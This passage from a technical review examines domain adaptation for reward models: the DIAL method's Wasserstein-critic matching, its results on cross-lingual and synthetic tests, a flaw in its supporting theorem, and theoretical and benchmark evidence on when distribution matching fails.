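DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language) applies this critic to reward models. Wu and Choudhury presented it at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference on machine learning. Their base model is Gemma-2b, a small open language model from Google, which turns each prompt and response into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Two heads sit on top of that vector:

- The reward head is the usual list of weights $w$.
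- The critic head is a small network with layers of 256 and 128 units, which gives a score $d_\psi(h)$.

The critic is more flexible than the reward head, in line with Ganin and colleagues' condition. It tries to maximize the gap between its average scores,

$$L_{\text{wd}}=\mathbb E_{\text{source}}[d_\psi(h)]-\mathbb E_{\text{target}}[d_\psi(h)],$$

minus a gradient penalty,

$$L_{\text{grad}}=\mathbb E\big[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat h}\, d_\psi(\hat h)\rVert-1)^2\big],$$

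where the points $\hat h$ include source vectors, target vectors and random points between them. The reward head has the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $L_{\text{pref}}$, averaged over source pairs only. With $\theta$ for the trainable weights of the language model, the full objective is

$$\min_{\theta,w}\Big\{L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\max_\psi\big[L_{\text{wd}}-\lambda_{\text{gp}}L_{\text{grad}}\big]\Big\}.$$

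Wu and Choudhury set $\lambda=0.01$ and $\lambda_{\text{gp}}=1$, with three critic steps per round. A round goes as follows:

1. Load a batch of labelled source pairs and unlabelled target responses. Pool the chosen and rejected source responses.
2. Freeze the language model and update the critic to increase its estimate of the distance, subject to the gradient penalty.
3. Freeze the critic and update the language model to reduce the estimated distance.
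4. Update the language model and the reward head to reduce the preference loss on the source pairs.

After training, the developer discards the critic and uses the reward head on target responses.

Because step 1 pools the responses, the critic gets no information about which source response people chose. DIAL is therefore a form of marginal matching. It can help only if good target responses end up near the chosen source responses and bad ones near the rejected ones, which the critic's objective does not require.

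Wu and Choudhury plotted the representations to see whether this happened. Before training, English and Korean responses formed separate groups, the situation in which a domain classifier gives little guidance. Ordinary training separated the chosen English responses from the rejected ones but left the Korean ones mixed. With DIAL, the two languages overlapped, and chosen responses in both languages clustered together, as did rejected ones. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are a useful illustration but weak evidence about which features the model uses.

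To keep adversarial training stable, Wu and Choudhury lowered the learning rate in one experiment and added weight decay, which favors smaller weights, in another. They list the added complexity and possible instability of adversarial training among DIAL's limitations.

### Results on new languages and tasks

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings against ordinary training on source data. They also trained "oracle" models on labelled target data to show how much room there was for improvement. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

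| Source → target | Measure | Ordinary training | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai, Chinese | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal text → original Reddit posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled pairs → full dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Argument fragments → whole essays | Pearson correlation | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 |

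The cross-lingual test used questions and answers from three Reddit forums (on legal advice, science and simple explanations), which Wu and Choudhury machine-translated into the three languages. DIAL beat ordinary training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. The largest gain was on legal advice in Korean, from 0.60 to 0.68. The exception was simple explanations in Chinese, where ordinary training already matched the model trained on target labels. On average, DIAL did as well as the model trained on target labels, without using any labels in the target language. A model trained on labels in both languages did somewhat better, at about 0.68.

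The second test used posts from the same forums. A language model rewrote them in highly formal English to make a "clean" source, and the originals, with their slang and spelling mistakes, were the target. DIAL closed a little over half the gap to the model trained on target labels.

In both tests, each text kept its original preference label. For example, a Korean translation of an English answer keeps the label based on Reddit users' choices. The relation between content and choice is therefore fixed by design, and the translation test can't show what happens when Korean readers prefer different answers from English readers. It also does little to test whether DIAL discards spurious cues. If users tended to pick the longer answer, that answer usually remains longer in translation, so a model that relies on length can still predict their choices. Both tests measure whether a model can apply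 the same judgments to unfamiliar wording, which is closer to covariate shift than to conditional shift.

The third test has no change of domain. Wu and Choudhury drew ten labelled pairs at random from CValues, a safety dataset, and used 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset as the target. DIAL scored 0.85, 0.97 and 0.94 on three sets of ten, so the result depended on which pairs were drawn. This is good evidence that unlabelled text can make up for scarce labels. Good and bad responses in this dataset are evidently easy to tell apart, since the model trained on all the labels made almost no mistakes.

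In the essay test, the source was fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, of roughly 10 to 100 words. The target was whole essays of 200 to 600 words. Of the four tests, this is the only one in which people graded the source and target as separate datasets, and the one in which DIAL closed the smallest part of the gap, about 18%. Much of that gain did not depend on matching. One baseline, trained only on the fragments with an extra loss for predicting the words of the better ones, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.567. On Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only whether the order is right, it scored slightly higher than DIAL, at 0.562 against 0.556. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the fragments and essays were too different to align well. The separate grading could also have contributed, because what makes a good rebuttal may differ from what makes a good essay.

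Another experiment on the Korean legal questions varied the split of a fixed amount of data between labelled English and unlabelled Korean. Accuracy peaked at about 60% English and 40% Korean. Wu and Choudhury expected such a peak because their bound on the target error adds the Wasserstein distance to the source error.

DIAL can also adapt a reward model while a language model trains against it. As the language model changes, its responses drift away from the ones people originally compared. Wu and Choudhury treated the original responses as the source and the language model's latest responses as the target. After each of 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, they sampled one new response per prompt and used DIAL to update the reward model.

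The prompts came from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse, some of which only sound harmful ("How do I kill a Python process"). A larger language model judged whether each response complied or refused, and its judgment served as the true reward. With DIAL, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the final language model did better on held-out prompts. The experiment used only 227 training prompts. DIAL also gave the reward model extra training on the preference data in every round, and Wu and Choudhury don't report a run with that training but without the critic. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra training, although the original reward model had already converged.

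### Other uses of unlabelled target data

A model can also learn from unlabelled target text without matching. One of Wu and Choudhury's baselines continued pretraining the language model to predict the next word in this text while it learned preferences from the source. In the cross-lingual test, this did no better on average than ordinary training (about 0.62), so getting better at reading Korean apparently doesn't always make a model better at judging Korean answers.

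Another option is to create labels for the target domain. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) had a larger language model answer the target prompts and counted its answers as preferred to the existing ones. The study trained language models rather than reward models alone. In one test, a model with 8 billion parameters moved from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news. An AI judge preferred its summaries to the reference news summaries 36% of the time when it was fine-tuned on the Reddit summaries, and 83% of the time when it was fine-tuned on the larger model's answers. However, the outputs of models trained this way became much less varied, and the labels were based on an assumption that the larger model's answers are better, not on people's choices in either domain.

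Robotics research uses the Wasserstein idea to transfer preference labels between tasks. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a method that finds the best overall match between movements in two tasks, then copies the preference labels from source pairs to target pairs. When *PrefO2O* (2026) trains a reward model, it gives a target pair full weight only if the pair's match in the source is unambiguous and its representation lies close to the source data. DIAL has no comparable safeguard. Its domain loss pulls all target responses towards the source, including those with no good counterpart there.

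### A test with a false rule

Wu and Choudhury's most relevant experiment for spurious cues is synthetic. They listed 100 foods in each of five categories: desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. Each example shows five foods, four from a home category and one from another, and the reward model should give the highest score to the odd one out. The home category is the domain. If desserts are the home category in every source example, a model can get them all right by learning to prefer whatever isn't a dessert.

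This false rule shows up clearly in the unlabelled target data. Each source list has one non-dessert among its five items. If fruits are the target and the odd item is equally likely to come from any of the other four categories, each target list has at least four non-desserts, and three times out of four it has five.

| Rule | Share of source items that fit | Share of target items that fit | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
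|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the odd one out" | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| "Is not a dessert" | 20% | 95% | 100% | 15% |

A domain classifier that used only the false rule, and predicted "target" for anything other than a dessert, would be wrong 12.5% of the time. That gives a distance of 1.5 out of a possible 2, while the true rule gives a distance of 0. Both rules are perfect on the source, so the preference loss is the same for both, and even a small penalty on the distance should favor the true one.

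Averaged over all 20 combinations of source and target category, ordinary training had an accuracy of 0.318 on the target and DIAL had 0.559. Chance is 0.2, because there are five items to choose from. DIAL did better in every combination. When the source was desserts and the target was fruits, accuracy was 0.363 with ordinary training and 0.686 with DIAL. When the source was fruits and the target was snacks, ordinary training scored 0.091, well below chance, and DIAL scored 0.455.

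DIAL still got 44% of the target examples wrong, though without a model trained on target labels for comparison, it is hard to know how well Gemma-2b could have done. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to which rule a model learned. Ordinary training on fruits scored 0.649 when tested on vegetables, and training on vegetables scored 0.708 on fruits, both far above the average for ordinary training. The language model probably represents fruits and vegetables as similar, so a reward for being unlike a fruit also picks out the odd item in most lists of vegetables.

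Matching could work here because the false rule fits 20% of items in one domain and 95% in the other. The opening phrase in the numerical example has no such difference in frequency, since half of the responses in each domain contain it.

A false rule can survive distribution matching even when it produces a detectable difference between the source and target data. Wu and Choudhury give an example in which every source list has four fruits and a vegetable, and every target list has four vegetables and a fruit. They point out that the model could align its representations of fruits and vegetables and still learn the false reward "not a fruit". This reward picks the right item in every source list but a wrong one in every target list.

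The reward head needs some difference between fruits and vegetables, but the difference can be tiny. Suppose one component of the representation is 1 for fruits and 0 for vegetables. Fruits make up 80% of the source items and 20% of the target items, so the Wasserstein distance on that component is 0.6. If the network shrinks the component by a factor of 100, the distance falls to 0.006. The reward head can then multiply its weight on that component by 100 and produce exactly the same rewards.

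Wu and Choudhury recommend more varied target data, to push the model towards representing "fits the list" and "does not fit" instead of particular foods. Variety would make category features differ between the domains in more ways, but it wouldn't stop the network from shrinking those features. Limiting the size of the reward head's weights would address the shrinking more directly, because shrunken features could then no longer produce large differences in reward.

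## Why matched distributions do not identify the causal features

Limiting the reward head's weights would stop a network from encoding a false reward in a shrunken feature. But matching can also fail when the source and target representations have identical distributions and the model fits the source perfectly.

### The argument for matching

The usual case for matching rests on a theorem about classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set $H$ of rules that predict a yes-or-no label. For preference pairs, the label records which of the two responses the person chose. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the shares of source and target examples that rule $h$ gets wrong. The theorem uses two more quantities:

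$$d=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|P_S(h\neq h')-P_T(h\neq h')\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

The domain distance $d$ takes the two rules whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains, and measures that difference. It needs no labels. The best joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single rule can reach across both domains, so computing it takes labels from both. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, every rule satisfies

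$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d+\lambda.$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest joint error. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most $d$ higher than in the source. In the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding $d$ and the target error of $h^*$ to this rate gives the bound.

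The argument for matching then has four premises:

1. Target error is at most source error plus domain distance plus the best joint error.
2. Training on labelled source data makes the source error small.
3. Matching makes the distance small.
4. Some rule does well in both domains, so the best joint error is small.

If all four hold, the target error is small. The first is a theorem, and a developer can check the second and third on held-out data. The fourth is an assumption, because a developer without target labels cannot compute $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that when no rule does well in both domains, nobody can expect to find a good target rule by training only on the source. They had in mind cases like spam filtering, where one rule can do well in both domains because users broadly agree on what counts as spam.

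The fourth premise has a further problem. The theorem holds for a fixed set of rules, but matching changes the representation, and with it the set of rules a model can express. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that when a network discards information, only the rules that don't need it remain. With fewer rules available, the largest difference in disagreement can only fall or stay the same, and the best joint error can only rise or stay the same. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) restates this result under the heading "Invariance hurts adaptability". It adds that the gain from a smaller distance has to outweigh the rise in $\lambda$, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

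Matching is useful only when the distance between the domains is large in the original text. If both that distance and $\lambda$ were small, the bound would already cover ordinary training on the source. When the distance is large, matching has to change the representation, so the relevant $\lambda$ is the one after the change. $\lambda$ may well be small on the original text of related domains, such as English and Korean versions of the same forum, but that doesn't guarantee it will be small after matching.

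### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the worst possible value. The inputs are numbers spread evenly over one interval in the source and another in the target. The network adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number.

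| | Original inputs $x$ | Label is 1 when | Representation $z$ | Label is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | $x>-\tfrac12$ | 0 to 1 | $z>\tfrac12$ |
| Target | 1 to 2 | $x<\tfrac32$ | 0 to 1 | $z<\tfrac12$ |

On the original inputs, the rule "label 1 between −½ and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain. In the new representation, both domains are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so every distance between their distributions is zero. But source and target points at the same position now have opposite labels. Any prediction there is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a rule's source and target errors always sum to 1, and a model that learns the source perfectly gets every target example wrong.

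A network that reflected the target numbers, turning $x$ into $2-x$, would have worked. The reflected numbers would also have covered the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and their labels would have agreed with the source. Both networks reach zero distance and zero source error, so a developer with only source labels and unlabelled target data has no evidence for preferring one to the other.

The solution that training finds depends on where the network starts and what it can easily represent. A pretrained language model probably has some features that respond to the same meaning in English and Korean. Aligning the two languages correctly should then take less change than aligning them in reverse, which may explain why DIAL did well on translated questions. Bouvier and colleagues call built-in assumptions of this kind "inductive bias" and argue that alignment depends on them. This is a reasonable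 basis for expecting matching to work on translations, but a much weaker one for expecting it to work on two communities that may want different things.

### Choosing between two features

A network that treats both domains alike, with no separate shift for each, can still keep the wrong feature. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, each input is a point in a square, with horizontal and vertical coordinates from −1 to 1. In both domains, the label is 1 when the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two coordinates have opposite signs, and target points lie in the upper right and lower left, where they have the same sign.

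Suppose the network can keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate on its own is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both domains, so keeping either one gives a perfect match. Either one also predicts every source label, because the two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source. In the target, the vertical coordinate gives an error of 0 and the horizontal coordinate gives an error of 1.

The labelling rule is the same in both domains, so this is only covariate shift. The vertical coordinate is a representation that matches perfectly across the domains and predicts the labels perfectly. Johansson and colleagues show that matching methods can't reliably find the right rule unless such a representation exists, and this example proves that its existence isn't enough.

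The example lacks *overlap*, which means that every kind of target input has some chance of appearing in the source. A single labelled source point in the upper right quarter would rule out the horizontal rule, which predicts 0 there, because the point's label would be 1. When the labelling rule is fixed and the source covers the target, a developer doesn't need to match feature distributions and can instead give more weight to source examples that are more common in the target. The estimates become noisy, though, if some of those examples are rare in the source.

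Feature distributions can even match more closely when the source covers less of the target. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems, one in which the source covers the whole target and one in which it misses a significant part. Maximum mean discrepancy is smaller in the second problem, although only the first has enough information for a solution. They propose penalizing a representation only where target examples fall in regions with little source data. Their resulting bound still contains a term for information the representation has lost, and that term requires target labels.

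The numerical example with the opening phrase is almost the reverse. Source A contains every combination of correctness and phrase, so there is overlap, but the relation between the phrase and the choice changes. Each feature alone has the same distribution in both domains, but their joint distribution differs, because the two are both present or both absent in 70% of source A responses and 30% of target responses. If the network computes its features in the same way in both domains, it can match the distributions perfectly only by dropping one of the two features.

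The next table applies the Ben-David bound to the three options. Each allowed rule selects either the response with a given feature or the one without it, and the model uses the rule with the lowest source error.

| Features kept | Source error | Distance | Best joint error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and phrase | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
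| Phrase alone | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Correctness alone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A developer can measure only the source error and the distance. Their sum is 0.50 with both features, 0.10 with the phrase alone and 0.25 with correctness alone. A developer who minimizes this sum will therefore keep only the phrase, which gives the highest full bound. Dropping correctness raises the best joint error from 0.50 to 1.00, and the developer cannot detect this from the data available for training.

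The training loss leads to the same choice. With both features, the Bradley-Terry loss on source A is 0.28. Dropping correctness raises it to 0.33, and dropping the phrase raises it to 0.56. Suppose the penalty is the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.40 with both features and 0 with either alone, and that the network can keep or drop features but not rescale them. Keeping both features is then best if the penalty's weight is below about 0.12, and dropping correctness is best if it is higher. Dropping the phrase is never best. Accuracy in the target is 10% whether the network keeps both features or drops correctness, but dropping correctness raises the average loss there from 1.70 to 2.08.

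Reweighting the source doesn't help, despite the overlap. If we weight source pairs in proportion to how common their combination of features is in the target, the chosen response contains the phrase in 81% of the weighted data but is correct in only 46%, so correctness appears to predict the choice worse than chance.

A network that can recognize the domain, as any network can when the domains are languages, has more ways to match the distributions. It can record "phrase present" in the source and "phrase absent" in the target. The two recorded features then coincide in 70% of responses in both domains, so the match is exact, and a reward head trained on source A is 90% accurate in the target. Alternatively, the network can record the phrase the same way in both domains and swap "correct" with "wrong" in the target. The matching objective and the source loss have the same values as before,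 but accuracy in the target is 10%.

A better algorithm would not solve this without further assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) covers any method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It proves that an unchanged labelling rule does not guarantee success, even with either a small distance between the domains or a small best joint error. In one example, source and target points alternate along a line with tiny gaps between them. All source points have label 0 and all target points have label 1. The distance is almost zero, and one labelling rule covers both domains, but a threshold learned from the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

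### Frequency and relation to the choice

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that separates what matching controls from what it leaves out. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the probability that the label is 1, given the features, in the source and in the target. Then, with a distance similar to the one above,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d+\min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb E_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

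The last term measures how much the relation between features and labels changes between domains. For correctness alone it is 0, because the correct response wins 75% of pairs in both domains. For the phrase alone it is 0.8, because the response with the phrase wins 90% of pairs in source A and 10% in the target. The bound is therefore 0.25 for correctness and 0.90 for the phrase, which equal the target errors in the table.

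A feature can differ between domains in its frequency, its relation to the choice, or both. Marginal matching responds only to differences in frequency.

| | Relation to the choice is stable | Relation to the choice shifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency is stable** | Matching keeps the feature, as it should. Example: correctness in the numerical example. | Matching keeps the feature, though it misleads in the target. Example: the opening phrase. |
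| **Frequency shifts** | Matching removes or distorts a useful feature. Example: answer quality, when a better language model wrote the target responses. | Matching removes a misleading feature, as it should. Example: "is not a dessert". |

Matching succeeded in the odd-one-out test because the false rule there changed in both respects. It may also work when a cue is specific to one domain, such as a forum's slang or a particular language model's boilerplate. It is less likely to work for length, flattery or formatting, which occur in every domain and can raise approval in some domains and lower it in others.

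The table does not take causation into account. Answer quality is a cause of people's choices on any sensible account, yet matching may remove it. Whether matching keeps technical language depends on how often technical answers appear on each forum, which has nothing to do with why people choose them.

The table treats features one at a time. The way two features combine may also force a network to drop one whose frequency is stable, as the numerical example shows.

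### A gap in the theorem for DIAL

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a theorem that contains no best joint error and no term for a change in the labels. Let $f$ be the true reward, which determines which response in a pair is the winner and which the loser. They define the error of a learned reward $r$ in a domain as

$$\epsilon(r,f)=\mathbb E\big[\sigma\big(r(\text{loser})-r(\text{winner})\big)\big],$$

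the average probability that $r$ assigns to the wrong choice. If $r$ is $K$-Lipschitz, so that moving a response by a distance $\delta$ changes its reward by at most $K\delta$, the theorem states that

$$\epsilon_T(r,f)\le\epsilon_S(r,f)+\tfrac12 K\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target responses (each taken together with its prompt). This would be a remarkable result. It would guarantee good predictions of people's preferences in the target from source labels and unlabelled text alone, whatever people in the target actually preferred.

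The proof wrongly replaces $\epsilon(r,f)$ with the average of $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ over pairs of responses $y$ and $y'$. This average depends on $r$ but not on which response $f$ ranks higher. When the two responses are in random order, it is exactly ½ for every reward model, good or bad, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. The average is stable across domains, but it doesn't measure error. The proof also has a smaller flaw. It averages over $y'$ to get a function of $y$ alone, but $y'$ comes from a different distribution in each domain, so this gives two different functions. The Wasserstein distance only limits how much the average of one function can change.

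A counterexample, which is not from the paper, shows that the statement itself is false. It has one prompt, whose responses lie on a line. In the source, the two responses are at 2.5 and −2.5, and people prefer the one at 2.5. In the target, they are at 2.4 and −2.4, and people prefer the one at −2.4. The learned reward is a response's position on the line, so $K=1$.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
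|---|---|---|
| Source error | $\sigma(-2.5-2.5)$ | 0.007 |
| Wasserstein distance | each response moves by 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stated bound on target error | $0.007+\tfrac12\times1\times0.1$ | 0.057 |
| Actual target error | $\sigma(2.4-(-2.4))$ | 0.992 |

The true error is more than 17 times the bound. The example also satisfies the theorem's assumption that both domains share one true reward, because the four responses are at four different positions. The true reward can be high at 2.5 and −2.4 and low at 2.4 and −2.5. This requires it to change very quickly between neighbouring points, which the theorem allows.

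The theorem by Shen and colleagues, whose method DIAL builds on, avoids this mistake. It has a Wasserstein term of the same form but keeps the best joint error. Its proof uses a lemma that requires both of the functions it compares to be $K$-Lipschitz, so the best joint error can be dropped only if the true labelling is also $K$-Lipschitz. With yes-or-no labels, this means that examples with opposite labels are at least $1/K$ apart.

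A similar assumption repairs the result for preferences. Suppose that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with a true reward $f$ that is $K_f$-Lipschitz. For a single prompt, with both responses in each pair drawn independently from the domain's distribution, the bound becomes

$$\epsilon_T(r,f)\le\epsilon_S(r,f)+\tfrac12(K+K_f)\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T).$$

This holds because moving one response by a small distance changes the error on a pair by at most $(K+K_f)/4$ times that distance, and each pair has two responses. The published version is the case $K_f=0$, in which people have no preferences. In the counterexample, the true reward must fall from about 2.5 to about −2.4 over a distance of 0.1 to match the table. That puts $K_f$ near 49 and the bound near 2.5, which is true but too large to guarantee anything.

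Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, make a weaker assumption. They pair source and target examples by optimal transport and let a small share of the pairs have labels that differ by more than a set multiple of the distance between the two examples. Their bound on the target error grows with that share and still has a joint-error term. They comment that adaptation can work only if some rule predicts well in both domains. In the counterexample, every response has the opposite status from its nearest counterpart, so the assumption fails for all of them unless the multiple is at least 10.

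These repairs are harder to use than they look. Wu and Choudhury's theorem uses the distance between prompts and responses themselves, which training cannot change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between their *representations*. A theorem about representations would have to assume that the true reward varies slowly across the representation, and training also changes how quickly it varies. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the network maps points with opposite labels to the same representation, so no Lipschitz assumption can hold there, even if one held for the original inputs.

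Target labels are a more dependable fix, and a few may be enough. In the numerical example, the phrase and correctness favor different responses in 70% of target pairs, and people choose the correct response in 96% of those. A majority vote over five such labelled pairs would identify the better rule with a probability above 99.9%. The same approach applies to a real network, but it would need more labels because it has far more than two candidate rules. Ben-David and colleagues analyze training that gives target labels a weight $\alpha$ and source labels a weight $1-\alpha$. The gap between this weighted error and the target error is at most $(1-\alpha)(d+\lambda)$. Giving target labels half the weight therefore halves the contribution of the distance $d$ and the best joint error $\lambda$, though a small target sample adds noise.

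### When the target has more good responses

Matching causes a different problem when the two domains contain different shares of good responses. Suppose half of the source responses and 80% of the target responses are good, and a model must label each response good or bad. If the representations match perfectly, the model labels the same share $q$ of responses good in both domains. Its source error is then at least $|q-0.5|$ and its target error at least $|q-0.8|$. The two errors add up to at least 0.3 for any $q$, so a model with no source errors gets at least 30% of target responses wrong.

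Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the labels in the two domains, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the representations. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the representations do. It also covers imperfect matches, and it implies that once the label shares differ enough, pushing the representations closer together raises the minimum total error. The bound is not tight. When the label shares are 50% and 80% and the representations match perfectly, it gives a minimum total error of only 0.04, while the direct argument gives 0.3. In the interval example, both domains have equal shares of the two labels, so the bound is 0,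 but the errors sum to 1 because equal label shares do not prevent a reversed alignment.

Johansson and colleagues tested a change in label shares on handwritten digits by keeping all ten digits in the source and removing more and more of them from the target. The source still covered everything in the target, so ordinary training should have been a good baseline. The domain-adversarial network did steadily worse as the label shares moved apart. When the researchers kept its representation but refitted the final classifier on target labels, the network did almost as well as a model trained fully on the target. The representation had therefore kept the information needed to tell the digits apart. The classifier trained on the source was misclassifying target digits, presumably because matching had mixed them with source digits of other classes.

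One remedy is to weight the source examples before matching. If 50% of source responses and 80% of target responses are good, each good source response would count 1.6 times and each bad one 0.4 times, which makes the weighted source 80% good. Bouvier and colleagues show that, with suitable weights, a perfect match no longer conflicts with different label shares. Finding the weights is difficult because the developer has to estimate the share of good responses in the target without labels. Bouvier and colleagues use the model's own predictions in place of labels, which works only as far as those predictions are right.

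Reward models only need to rank responses to the same prompt, and the lower bound does not carry over to ranking. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both domains. In the source, the bad half of the responses score below 0.5 and the good half above it. In the target, the bad 20% score below 0.2 and the good 80% above it. The score distributions match exactly, and every good response still outranks every bad one in both domains. The lower bound does apply when scores are used as absolute judgments of quality, for example to filter out bad answers. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would wrongly reject the 30% of target responses that score between 0.2 and 0.5.

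Some of the information that matching removes is also less important for ranking. For example, the two responses in a pair usually share a language and topic, so the effects of those features cancel. Losing the topic can still do harm, because a model without it can't tell when to reward a formal tone.

The problem of reversed alignment remains in full. In the example with evenly spread scores, the bad 20% of target responses could just as well score above 0.8, with the good responses below. The distribution of scores would be the same, but every comparison between a good and a bad response would be wrong. Matching pairs instead of single responses makes the reversal even harder to detect. The order of the two responses in an unlabelled pair is arbitrary, so the differences in score are distributed symmetrically around zero, and reversing every preference in the target leaves that distribution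 unchanged.

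## How adversarial adaptation has fared in wider tests

The theorems prove that matching can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. Zhao and colleagues followed theirs with an experiment, training Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial network on three sets of digit images. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. The share of each digit differs between sets.

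In the four combinations of source and target that Zhao and colleagues plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. When they made the digit shares more unequal, for example by removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST while leaving USPS complete, the decline became stronger, as their lower bound predicts.

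Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but a developer can't identify the peak without target labels. The developer can see source accuracy, which suggests that training should continue.

### Results on realistic shifts

WILDS is a collection of datasets with differences between domains that come up in practice, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of these datasets and compared several ways to use them. Adversarial adaptation scored below ordinary training on all six of the datasets where they tested it.

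| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photos | Macro F1 | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Accuracy | 82.0 | 68.4 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 |
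| Star ratings of product reviews | Accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 | 53.3 |

The first two differences are well within the variation between runs. The tumour result also varies, with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points, but its gap of almost 14 points is hard to dismiss as noise.

The tumour results also show that the unlabelled data contained useful information. Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy to 91.4% by pretraining a network on the unlabelled slides with a self-supervised method called SwAV, then training it in the ordinary way on the labelled ones. Matching lowered accuracy even though it used the same slides.

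In some ways the test favored adversarial adaptation. Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled data from a separate validation domain, which a developer with labels from only one domain would not have. They also checked their implementation on DomainNet, a standard benchmark, where adversarial adaptation beat ordinary training when models trained on photos had to recognize objects in sketches. So the method can work, but the benchmarks on which researchers developed it may have made it look more reliable than it is.

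### Different shares of each class

Standard adaptation benchmarks rarely vary the share of each class, so they tend to miss the problem seen in Zhao and colleagues' digit runs. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) took 56 source and target pairs from 14 datasets of images, tables and text, and resampled each target to change its class shares by different amounts. They tested 13 adaptation methods on the resulting 560 pairs, training more than 30,000 models.

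The methods often beat ordinary training when the source and target data had equal or similar class shares, but nearly all of them fell below it when the shares differed severely. Those that fell below included methods that don't match distributions, such as those that train on the model's own predictions for the target data. Two variants of adversarial adaptation designed for unequal class shares also often fell below ordinary training.

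Defenders of adversarial adaptation can take some comfort from the next result. Garg and colleagues added two corrections to the existing methods:

1. Before each pass through the data, draw a source sample with equal numbers from each class. Do the same for the target, using the model's current predictions in place of labels.
2. After training, estimate the true class shares in the target. Multiply the model's probability for each class by that class's estimated share, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

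The corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class shares differed greatly, but changed it by less than half a point when the shares were the same. On tables of data, the best method overall was a corrected form of adversarial adaptation in which the domain classifier also receives the model's class predictions. On the single text dataset, which covered toxicity in online comments, the best method was ordinary training with only the second correction.

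The second correction does nothing for a reward model that only ranks responses. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a response a 40% chance of being good, and 80% of target responses are good. The corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2}\approx 0.73.$$

The correction moves the response from "bad" to "good", but it multiplies every response's odds by the same factor of 4, so their order stays the same. The first correction could still help with ranking, because it changes which target responses the network is trained to align with which source responses. Like Bouvier and colleagues' weights, this correction depends on the model's own predictions.

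Garg and colleagues selected models without using target labels, as a developer would have to. When they instead stopped training when target accuracy was highest, results improved by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. Published results that use target labels for this choice can therefore be considerably better than a developer would get.

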